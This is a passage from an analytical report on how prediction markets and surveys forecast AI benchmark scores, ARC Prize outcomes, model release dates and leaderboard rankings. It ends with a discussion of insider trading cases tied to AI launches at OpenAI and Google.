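| 85% on the original private set by end of 2025 | no record | 9% (13 September) | 12% (29 October) | prize unclaimed |
| 85% on the ARC-AGI-1 public leaderboard by 1 January 2026 | 91% (20 June) | no record | 82% (29 October) | no ruling on record |

The November price for the second contract is doubtful, because the page shows the same number of traders and volume as in September. No price history seems to survive for Manifold's contract on the 2024 grand prize, which nobody won. Kalshi doesn't appear to have listed any contract on ARC-AGI.

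*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and that the best scored 24% on the private set. Traders were right to doubt that the winner would reach 50%, and they grew more doubtful as the deadline approached, so the contract's Brier score improved from 0.044 in June to 0.004 at the end of October.

Users still expected too high a score in a companion market, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, where they bet on which ten-point range would contain the winning score. Around mid-September, their prices implied an expected score of 41.5%. They gave the correct range, 20% to 30%, a 23% chance, and all higher ranges a combined chance of about 73%.

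Metaculus users were much closer on a similar question. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) covered the top score on the contest's own leaderboard on 31 August, and forecasting closed on 1 August. The median forecast was 24%, and users gave only a 9% chance of a score above 30%. Manifold's traders had some reason to expect a higher score because their date was two months later, but 41.5% would have required a steep rise. ARC Prize listed a top score of 27% on the contest leaderboard at one point before the contest ended.

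Manifold's prices also contradicted each other. The ranges from 50% upwards added up to 25.5%, while the separate contract on a score of at least 50% was priced at 16%. A trader could have locked in a profit of more than nine points, whatever the winning score, by buying Yes in the second market and betting against those ranges in the first. The market on ranges had 29 traders, and nobody had closed the gap.

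Some of the optimism came from expectations for OpenAI's GPT-5, which couldn't have won the prize however well it did. In the comments on Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, one trader recalled that a linked market had climbed above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, which then disappointed. Another asked, "what do commercial LLMs have to do with this market?"

### A correct No shortly before a near miss

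Polymarket's main contract on ARC-AGI-2 would pay if any team scored 85% on the private set by 3 November 2025 and ARC Prize confirmed it. Struct shows 326 traders and $135,000 of volume. In the last trades, Yes sold for between 0.1 and 5.8 cents. No earlier prices seem to survive, so we can't tell what traders thought in the summer. The same threshold appeared in a Polymarket bundle of AI events for 2025.

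A price near zero was correct. Frontier models had a verified score of 3.0% in May 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2025), a news summary of the organizers' results, reports that in December the best commercial model scored 37.6% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% with added software from the firm Poetiq. The contract would have resolved No even if its rule had allowed closed models and unlimited spending.

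But in February 2026, little more than three months after the deadline, a model had a verified score of 84.6%, and by July the figure was 92.5%. Anyone who concluded from the one-cent price of Yes in early November that 85% was years away would have been badly wrong. The price didn't indicate how soon after the deadline a model would reach 85%, because a trader who expected that in March 2026 and one who expected it in 2040 would both have paid almost nothing for a contract ending in November 2025.

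A smaller market tracked the pace of progress more closely. Manifold's *Google DeepMind announces a model that outperforms humans on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* required a verified score above 60% before 15 January 2026, and traders put the chance of that at 13% in September. Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software scored 54%, six points short. Only 11 people had traded in the market, and no ruling is on record.

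Polymarket had also listed contracts on whether a team would reach 20% by the end of April or the end of June 2025. Yes shares in both were almost worthless in their last trades, and the winning contest entry passed 20% later in the year. The contracts' trading volume is a poor guide to how much thought went into the prices, because some trades add thousands of dollars to it after the outcome is all but certain. In one of the last trades that Struct lists for the June contract, a trader paid about $4,815 for No shares at 99.9 cents each, to make less than $5 if they paid out.

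### A bet on models that couldn't enter

The trader who recommended buying Yes on benchmarks where AI already scored above 10% called ARC-AGI-2 the "obvious" candidate. He made that bet on Manifold, then noticed that his contract's price hadn't moved when xAI released Grok 4 earlier in July 2025, even though Grok 4 had improved on earlier models' results.

That made him suspicious, so he read the contest's rules on computing and open code. Neither Grok 4 nor any commercial model that beat it would count. He sold his shares and called the mistake "kind of embarrassing".

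His view of the technology held up well. Within about seven months, a commercial model came within half a point of 85%. But if he had kept a bet on the winning contest entry reaching 50%, he would have lost, because that entry scored 24%. He had looked for a market on the public leaderboard instead but found none. A trader who understood the models could therefore have had good reason both to be optimistic about AI and to sell Yes on the prize.

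### What a prize price forecasts

Prize prices reflected the spending limit as well as companies' willingness to publish their models. Even if OpenAI or Google decided to publish everything, their systems would still have to solve puzzles offline for no more than 42 cents each. The 2025 winner spent 20 cents a puzzle, whereas the o3 run that passed 85% on the older, easier test cost far too much to qualify even under Manifold's much looser limit.

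These prices are better read as forecasts of what cheap, open systems could do. That is a real technical question, but the answer can be very different for the best available AI. The gap was negligible before o3, but in December 2025 the contest winner trailed Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software by 30 points. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 entry that combined a program without neural networks with the previous year's winner. It scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, while commercial models were at 92.5% by July.

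A trader on Manifold pointed out that contest entrants could use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Progress at the big companies should then reach the contest after a delay. The price of a prize contract therefore depends on both the companies' progress and the length of that delay, and a reader can't tell from the price how much of the uncertainty comes from each.

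Prices for the 2026 grand prize suggest that traders respond to the difficulty of the test. In February 2025, before ARC-AGI-2 came out, Manifold had one contract on a win "by end of 2026" at 63% and another on a win "before January 2027" at 45%. The deadlines are the same, so the 18-point gap must come from different rules or careless pricing. By June, with the harder test in place, the contracts had fallen to 24% and 28%.

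The second contract's price was back at 55% in mid-December 2025. Contest entries were still scoring 24%, so buyers may have been reacting to the commercial models' scores or betting that open systems would soon catch up. The price fell to 46% in early February 2026 and was at 45% in mid-June.

By June, however, the prize had changed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announces that 2026 is the test's last year in the contest and that "the grand prize will be awarded this year to the top score". The organizers guarantee $500,000 for the best entries, whatever they score, and have moved the 85% target to a separate $200,000 bonus. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* gives 85% as its primary rule. If the threshold changes, the market instead depends on whether "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize" has been paid or there is a binding commitment to pay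 it.

A holder of Yes shares can argue that an entry scoring 35% would be enough. A holder of No can reply that the organizers' list of awards calls the money a "Top Score Award", so nobody will have won anything labelled the grand prize. One trader, apparently a bot, bet on No this spring and put the chance of Yes at about 12%, considering only whether an open entry could reach 85%. If that figure is right for the 85% route, the June price of 45% implies about a 38% chance that the contract pays out without it:

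(0.45 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.38

However, many traders may not have noticed that the contest's terms had changed. The contest opened under the new terms on 25 March, yet the price moved by only a point between February and June. The contract remains open because submissions close on 2 November 2026 and ARC Prize plans to announce results on 4 December.

### Several deadlines for ARC-AGI-3

Contracts on the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, avoid two of these problems. They depend on the public leaderboard, where commercial models can compete, and they cover a series of deadlines. In mid-June 2026, traders on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* put the chance of a 50% score at 15% before July, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. These prices implied a 37% chance that a model would first reach 50% in the second half of 2026, higher than for any other half-year.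 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that period, on 3 September, with the organizers' standard software.

This is a better forecast than a single low price could have been, but only 26 people had traded. The scoring also changed in April, when the organizers started comparing models with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best, and raised the maximum score for a level. This added only about half a point to scores. But the market's creator was "pretty annoyed", because people had already traded under the old method and the leaderboard no longer showed what a model would have scored under it.

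In May, the creator's other contract, Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, put OpenAI ahead at 32%, with Anthropic at 26%. At the time, the creator was considering whether to exclude models that relied on third-party software built around them. Astra achieved its result using software that lets a model carry forward its own notes, but ARC Prize supplied that software, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply.

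## Score thresholds on FrontierMath, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam

The ARC Prize's rules excluded commercial models, so contracts on the prize couldn't show how well traders forecast the performance of the best AI. Contracts on FrontierMath, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam did cover those models. In 2025, Manifold's traders overestimated scores on two of these benchmarks and underestimated the score on the third, which survey respondents had predicted almost exactly when asked a year earlier.

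FrontierMath, maintained by Epoch AI, is a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems that often take specialists hours or days to solve. A computer can check the answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real issues in open-source Python projects, and a model passes a task if its fix satisfies the project's tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the tasks as mainly simple bug fixes. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The exam's organizers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, so early scores were bound to be low (University of Sydney, 2026).

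### Prices and final scores

In spring 2025, the best model on the official leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam had scored about 19%. In late May, traders on Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* put the chance of a score above 50% by the end of the year at 55%. By 6 December, they had lowered it to 11%. The top score in January 2026 was 38.3%, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so traders had corrected most of their error about a month before the year ended.

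A second market, Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, gave only a 37% chance of a score of 50% or more at almost the same time. Both markets used the same leaderboard as their main source, so the 18-point gap probably came from careless pricing. Traders in the second market then moved away from the correct range, 30% to 40%. Between late May and 1 August, they cut its probability from 22% to 13% and raised the probability of a score of at least 40% from 57% to 79%. One trader on Manifold complained that an expected score of 53.6% was "quite high". The 14 forecasters on Metaculus's *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) were even further off, with a median of 64.6% in August.

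Early forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were also too high. In mid-2025, traders on Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* gave a 61% chance that the top score would be at least 85%. By 29 October, traders on another Manifold market, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, put that chance at 36% and gave 59% to the range that included the final score of 80.9%.

On FrontierMath, by contrast, the top score was higher than traders expected. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* originally grouped all scores above 30% into one range. OpenAI reported 32% early in the year, so Manifold opened a new version with higher ranges. By late October, traders in the new version gave 57% to a score below 35% and only 27% to a score of 40% or more. The final score was 40.7%. Traders in a separate Manifold market, *Top FrontierMath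 score in 2025?*, put the chance of at least 40% at 55% on 6 December.

Early in 2025, one trader on Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* was buying Yes at about 35%. Sceptics offered to bet thousands of mana on No at 35% to 40%, but the price still implied roughly a one-in-three chance of a score about twice as high as any model achieved that year.

Polymarket's thresholds were also far above the scores. Struct's *AI model scores 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* records $191,000 of trading, and its *GPT-5 scores above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam* records $107,000. Yes last sold for a tenth of a cent in both markets, so both almost certainly resolved No. Earlier prices don't seem to survive, and the final ones don't show whether traders foresaw the results.

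The outcomes below follow from the final scores. The exam's scores come from its leaderboard in January 2026.

| Venue | Threshold | Deadline | Earlier price | One to two months before | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | FrontierMath, 40% or more | end of 2025 | no record | 27% (29 October) | 40.7% | Yes |
| Manifold, separate market | FrontierMath, 40% or more | end of 2025 | no record | 55% (6 December) | 40.7% | Yes |
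| Manifold | FrontierMath, over 80% | end of 2025 | about 35% (early 2025) | no record | 40.7% | No |
| Manifold, two markets | SWE-bench Verified, 85% or more | end of 2025 | 61% (mid-2025) | 36% (29 October) | 80.9% | No |
| Manifold | Humanity's Last Exam, above 25% | end of 2025 | 93% (25 May) | no record | 38.3% | Yes |
| Manifold | Humanity's Last Exam, 40% or more | end of 2025 | 57% (24 May) | no record | 38.3% | No |
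| Manifold | Humanity's Last Exam, above 50% | end of 2025 | 55% (25 May) | 11% (6 December) | 38.3% | No |
| Manifold | Humanity's Last Exam, above 75% | end of 2025 | 18% (25 May) | 5% (6 December) | 38.3% | No |
| Polymarket | FrontierMath, 90% or more | end of 2025 | no record | no record | 40.7% | No |
| Polymarket | Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 above 40% | 31 October 2025 | no record | no record | 25.3% | No |

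Three of the six earlier prices were on the wrong side of 50%, all too high. The six averaged about 53%, but only one of the events happened. Only one of the five later prices was on the wrong side, the 27% for FrontierMath, which was too low.

Three of the errors were too high and one was too low, but two of the high ones concern the same exam, so counting by benchmark gives two high and one low. The count also depends on which thresholds we pick from the range markets. For example, a 30% threshold on Humanity's Last Exam would have added a correct forecast, because traders gave it a 79% chance in May.

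### Nothing Ever Happens

In September 2025, Polymarket combined several of these thresholds in a contract called *Nothing Ever Happens: AI Edition*. It would pay Yes if none of five events occurred between 19 September and the end of the year:

- TIME named artificial intelligence its Person of 2025
- GPT-5 scored above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam
- an AI won gold at the mathematics olympiad
- an AI scored at least 90% on FrontierMath
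- an AI scored at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2

Struct shows 1,278 traders and $211,000 of volume for the contract. Yes sold for 99.9 cents in the last trades, so it almost certainly paid out, but no earlier prices seem to be available.

The olympiad had taken place in July, which left four events that could realistically happen. If a trader gave each a 5% chance and treated them as independent, Yes would be worth 0.95⁴, or about 81 cents. But a single strong model could have passed several thresholds at once, which raises the value of Yes. At the extreme, if the four events could only happen together, Yes would be worth 95 cents.

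The contract's payout is poor evidence that AI progress was slow, despite the contract's title. The best FrontierMath score rose substantially over the year, from 24% to 40.7%, but was still less than half the threshold.

Polymarket's *Google Gemini Parlay* would resolve Yes only if Google led a model ranking and Gemini 3 scored at least 40% on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam by 31 January 2026. Google's 38.3% on the exam fell just short. Struct's *Will Google Gemini 3 score at least 40% on the FrontierMath Benchmark* drew far more trading, at $613,000. It almost certainly also resolved No, because a later contract on any Gemini model reaching 40% was still trading at 57 cents in late April, according to Struct.

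Accrue's *Will Google Gemini 3 score at least 60% on the FrontierMath Benchmark* shows that the contract for the higher threshold resolved No, so traders were right to doubt that Gemini 3 would reach it. Three of the leading No traders had each paid an average of between 74 and 89 cents a share, which corresponds to Yes prices of 11 to 26 cents.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years of it or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

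| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
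| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was closer to the outcome than Manifold's prices were two months before the deadline. Some of that was luck, since a slightly weaker model in December would have left the score below 40%. Manifold's traders also had to guess which measurements would count, and by late October most of the year had passed without a score near 40%. The last estimate of the 22 forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was 42.4%.

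Four of the five benchmark results were above the forecast, two of them only slightly. The largest miss was on Cybench, where respondents expected scores to rise 27 points and they rose 47. Epoch AI found two likely reasons in some respondents' explanations. These respondents stressed the difficulty of the tasks instead of extrapolating from past scores, and they thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

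The forecasters expected the score on SWE-bench Verified to rise by 16 points, but it rose by 9. They had argued that companies were training hard for this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%.

Forecasts of the wider effects were worse. Revenue was almost double the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its own median forecast. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. Respondents also underestimated growth. Many assumed that revenue would at most triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, closing less than a quarter of the gap between the median forecast and actual revenue.

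The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, which gives a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for each. These questions resemble the contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI, because in both cases OpenAI applies its own definition and decides what to publish. OpenAI raised its ratings even though some respondents thought it had a reason to keep them low, but three related decisions by one company can't show that it will be equally ready to announce AGI.

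Respondents underestimated real-world effects more than benchmark scores, but the difference is smaller than it first looks. They anticipated a little under 60% of the rise on Cybench and about 40% of the rise in revenue, measured from the corrected starting figure. A percentage score can't exceed 100, which limits how far anyone can underestimate it, while revenue has no ceiling. Epoch AI suggests that people also had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

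Even a perfect forecast of a score may be weak evidence of how useful a model is. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on the AI systems' ability, because the systems had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would.

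Half of the survey's respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the other respondents, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on next year's scores therefore didn't show whose long-range date to believe. Two people can agree about future scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters.

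### Whose score counts

OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath in the company's own test, which gave the model a tool for running Python code. Manifold's market *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* resolved Yes on that basis in February 2025. One trader objected that the figure was more than double Epoch AI's own measurement and that companies have strong reasons to inflate their results. Another was about 95% sure the score was genuine, and argued that a system with extra computing power is still an AI system. They could both be right, since a company can report an honest score from a test with easier conditions.

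The same score might not have counted on Polymarket. The rule shown in Struct's *GPT-5 scores 70% on FrontierMath Benchmark* relies on Epoch AI's leaderboard and excludes studies that don't appear there.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. One trader on Manifold reported that an OpenAI agent had scored 49% with 16 tries. The AI Digest's rules exclude scores that depend on an automatic grader picking the best of many answers, because a human mathematician doesn't get that help. Under a looser rule, the 40% threshold could have settled before any model reached it in single attempts.

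Traders on Humanity's Last Exam also disagreed about which tools a model could use. When one asked on Manifold whether web search was allowed, another replied that "no matter what tools you add to AI, it still remains AI". A third asked about a live chat with human experts. Evaluators can't always choose which tools a model has. For Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, staff had to run FrontierMath by hand through Google's app, where the model could search the web and run code.

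Scores can differ enough between evaluators to decide a contract. Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on Humanity's Last Exam by June 30* had a threshold of 50%, and it gives GPT-5.5's score as anywhere from 44% to 57%, depending on the evaluator. The price of Yes was 57% on 13 May 2026 and, according to Polymarket, 27% three days later, with only about $200 traded in between.

### When the test changes

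Benchmarks often contain errors, and correcting them changes what a contract measures. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organizers removed faulty questions and ones that a model could easily answer by searching the web in April 2025, which left 2,500. The change was fairly harmless, since models scored about the same on the new version.

FrontierMath changed much more. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, and its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. A Manifold trader had assumed an error rate of about 10% when he argued that 90% would be much harder to reach than 80%. Not every error makes the grader reject a correct answer, but if even a quarter of these did, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored just below 90% on the old version and missed the threshold in Polymarket's 90%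 contract.

The correction arrived 18 days before the deadline for another set of Polymarket contracts, *Google Gemini score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* On 15 May, traders had given an 86% chance of a score of at least 40% and a 54% chance of at least 60%, on a problem set that Epoch AI was about to replace. Manifold's market on the top score in 2025 had a rule that the most comparable version would count in such a case, but Polymarket's January contract on Gemini 3 did not.

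In February 2026, OpenAI, one of the main users of SWE-bench Verified, said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

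That is about 82 faulty problems out of 500, or 16%, which may help explain why the 2025 score was well below the survey's 88%. Epoch AI had doubted this explanation in its review, partly because the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. But that leaves only about 65 problems that no model had solved, so models must have passed at least about 17 of the faulty ones. They may have guessed what the tests required or memorized the published fix.

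The faults matter even more for Manifold's open contract *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*. To score 95%, a model can fail at most 25 of the 500 problems, so it would have to pass at least 57 of the 82 with faulty tests. Traders gave 2026 a 41% chance in December 2025. By May, after the audit, the price had doubled to 82%, although only eight people had traded.

A score can also rise without a better model. Epoch AI upgraded the software and limits it uses to run SWE-bench Verified on 12 February 2026, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved significantly. Developers have been moving to a harder test with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. If they stop publishing results on SWE-bench Verified, a contract on it could resolve No because nobody reported a high enough score.

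### Scores in 2026

By May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the official leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam with 46.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had 64.7% on a different leaderboard. Traders on Polymarket's *Google Gemini score on Humanity's Last Exam by June 30?* gave a Gemini model a 62% chance of reaching 50%. Yet Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* lists an 8% chance, as of early June, that a Claude model would reach 50%, even though one had apparently already passed that score. The low price must largely reflect doubt that the official leaderboard would list such a result before the deadline.

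Kalshi's contracts run to the end of 2026 and use a different source, a Center for AI Safety (CAIS) website. Octagon AI listed the contract for a score of at least 50% at 87 cents and the one for at least 60% at 56 cents. If the score of 64.7% had counted, both contracts could have paid out already.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 corrected problems of FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Polymarket's 90% contract had expired less than nine months earlier. But Astra's score wouldn't settle a contract worded like the ones on Gemini, because those count only the three easier tiers.

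## Model release dates, leaderboard rankings and inside information

Contracts on benchmark scores have attracted less money than contracts on which company will top a public ranking on a set day or whether a company will release a model by a set date. Employees often know about a release before the public does, so accurate prices on release contracts may come from leaks as well as from good forecasting.

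### How the leaderboard contracts settle

The largest of these contracts use Arena's rankings. A visitor to the site sees two answers without the models' names, picks the better one, then learns which models wrote them. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) explains that Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. On the usual scale, which comes from chess ratings, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

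P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a five-point lead over another wins 50.7% of the votes between them. A contract on the top company pays a full dollar even when the lead is that small, although few people comparing the two models would notice a difference.

Voters also tend to favour long answers with headings and lists. Arena has a setting called style control, which estimates the effect of length and formatting on the votes and removes it from the scores. Two models can swap places when the setting changes. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* describes a Polymarket contract for October 2025 that used the table with style control off, while Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes one that used it with the setting on. Polymarket listed one of each for June 2026, so the same month could have two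 winners.

Both of those 2025 contracts broke ties by alphabetical order, which would have put Anthropic ahead of Google, and Google ahead of OpenAI. By May 2026 the rules compared ranks first and then scores, down to the unrounded values behind the table, so the alphabet would decide only an exact tie. Polymarket checks the table at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month. If the site is down, the contract waits for the first check after it comes back, according to Struct's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*

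Struct shows $6 million of trading by 10,893 people in the May 2026 contract. That is about 77 times the amount traded by early June in Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026.

A leaderboard contract is partly a bet on release dates. Near the end of the month, a trader can get most of the answer from the current leaderboard. The hard part is guessing whether a rival will release a better model in time for it to collect enough votes before noon on the last day.

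Kalshi's contract on the best AI at the end of 2026 has a longer horizon. On 14 August, Lance! reported Anthropic's Claude at 66.2%, OpenAI's ChatGPT at 14.5% and xAI's Grok at 9.4%, with $8.72 million traded. Traders had to allow for models that might be released over more than four months, so once the contract settles, these prices will be a better test of foresight than the price of a monthly contract in its last week.

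### Prices before a launch

In July 2026, Polymarket's traders put the chance that OpenAI would release GPT-6 Astra by 30 September as high as 78%. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. By 19 August, the price was about 72% for a release by 30 September and 59% for one by 15 September, according to 蕃新聞's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese report relaying Yahoo Finance. Traders on Myriad, another prediction market, gave a 39% chance of a release between 31 August and 6 September.

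OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. Only a limited set of organizations got access at first, which might not count as a public release, but OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users would get access within days, so both Polymarket contracts should have paid out. Their August prices would then have Brier scores of 0.08 for the later deadline and 0.17 for the earlier one.

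The market's probability fell only from 78% to 72% between mid-July and 19 August. If the daily chance of a release had stayed constant, the probability would have fallen to about 56%. Traders evidently thought a launch was getting close, despite the delay.

OpenAI delayed the model because it might be too capable in one respect, so news of greater ability was a reason to sell a contract on its release. This matters for AGI contracts because a company that believed it had built something close to AGI might have similar reasons to keep it private or say little about it.

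Prices for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash were more precise. ChainCatcher reported that in late November 2025, traders gave a 1% chance of a release by the end of that month, 9% by 15 December and 91% by 31 December. This implied an 82% chance of a release between 16 and 31 December, a window still more than two weeks away. Google released the model on 17 December, and none of the three prices was off by more than nine points.

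ChainCatcher suspected that some traders knew Google's schedule. One account, gladitya, had staked $14,000 on No for the first two deadlines and Yes for the third, and was already up more than 40%. Its shares were then worth between 91 and 99 cents, so it must have paid an average of about 70 cents or less. These trades are consistent with inside knowledge, but also with a guess that Google would want to release the model before the new year.

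Other contracts required the exact day. One was on whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 on 17 November 2025, and 448 people traded $497,000 in it, according to Struct. The model had to be available to the public, which included an open beta but not a closed one. Google launched it on 18 November, so a trader who bet on the 17th lost the whole stake despite being only a day off. That makes these contracts especially attractive to anyone who has seen the launch schedule.

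A single launch can also settle several markets at once, which makes a venue's record look longer than it is. Polymarket had markets on at least five deadlines for a Claude Mythos model in 2026, from 9 June to 31 July, with almost $4 million of trading between them. All five show Yes at 100% because Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, so they amount to a single test.

Traders' mistakes get less coverage than suspicious wins, so the famous cases can't show how accurate release prices usually are. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, took a broader approach to contracts on military action, regulatory decisions and company announcements. For a contract that resolved Yes, his score measures how much of the distance from the opening price to a dollar the market covered before the news became public:

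score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (1 − opening price)

If a contract opens at 40 cents and reaches 70 cents before the news, the score is 0.5. If it falls to 25 cents instead, the score is −0.25, because the price moved away from the right answer.

The median was negative in all six groups of contracts, between −0.88 and −0.16, which means that in the typical contract the price had fallen before the event happened. Part of this fall is the ordinary decline as a deadline approaches. After Nechepurenko adjusted for it, the median for a group that combined military and company events since 2024 rose from −0.55 to −0.34, which is still no sign of a leak.

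The sample is very small, however. Only 88 of 12,708 contracts produced a score, and only 12 of those scores held up when he took the price at a slightly different time. The method could score only one of the 32 contracts in known or suspected insider cases, so it may have missed the contracts where leaks occurred.

### Suspicion, allegation and punishment

In the clearest case at an AI laboratory, OpenAI fired an employee who, according to an internal message from Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the message from a report in Wired. OpenAI has not released the person's name or trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets concerned a launch or moved a price.

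Every trade on Polymarket is public, so outsiders can study wallets even though the owners' names are hidden. The analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets on events related to OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The events included the launches of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. In the table below, the figures on Sam Altman's return and the browser come from Tech Times, those on GPT-5.2 from The Information and those on Gemini 3.0 from Gizmodo.

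| Event | Trading | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023 | A new wallet made over $16,000, then went inactive | Suspicion |
| OpenAI's browser, October 2025 | 13 new wallets staked over $309,000 in the last hours before the launch | Suspicion |
| Gemini 3.0, November 2025 | One account made over $150,000 on the exact launch day | Suspicion |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Four accounts made over $13,000, having bet in the preceding week | Suspicion |
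| Google's Year in Search, 4 December 2025 | The same account as for Gemini 3.0 risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million | Criminal and civil charges |
| Unknown event at OpenAI | Undisclosed | OpenAI found a breach and fired the employee |

A large bet shortly before a launch can look suspicious but reveal little new information. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* reports that one new wallet bet $40,000 on the browser and made $7,000. That profit implies an average price of about 85 cents, so other traders already thought the launch was likely, and the bet added little to what they believed even if the wallet's owner was an insider.

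The Google case has gone furthest. In May 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at the company, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used the account AlphaRaccoon to bet on Google's annual list of popular searches after looking at confidential data. The announcement doesn't mention Gemini, so it is still only a suspicion that the account's successful bets on the Gemini launch relied on inside information.

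The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Kalshi's regulator, filed its own complaint, seeking fines, a trading ban and repayment of profits. CFTC (2026), a notice on Mondo Visione, announced the complaint the next day. Courthouse News reported that Google put the engineer on leave and told the Associated Press that he had used a tool available to all employees. If that is right, a very large number of people could have placed the same bets.

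American law covers trading on a leaked launch date less clearly than these charges suggest. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) explains that most event contracts probably aren't securities, so the rules on insider trading in shares don't apply. The CFTC's anti-fraud rule permits trading on lawfully obtained commercial information if there is no deception. Wire fraud requires the secret to have had commercial value to its owner. Prosecutors seem to have prepared for the wire fraud requirement, since Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) lists advertising revenue and the value of a coordinated launch among Google's reasons for secrecy. An AI company could give similar reasons for keeping a new model's release date secret.

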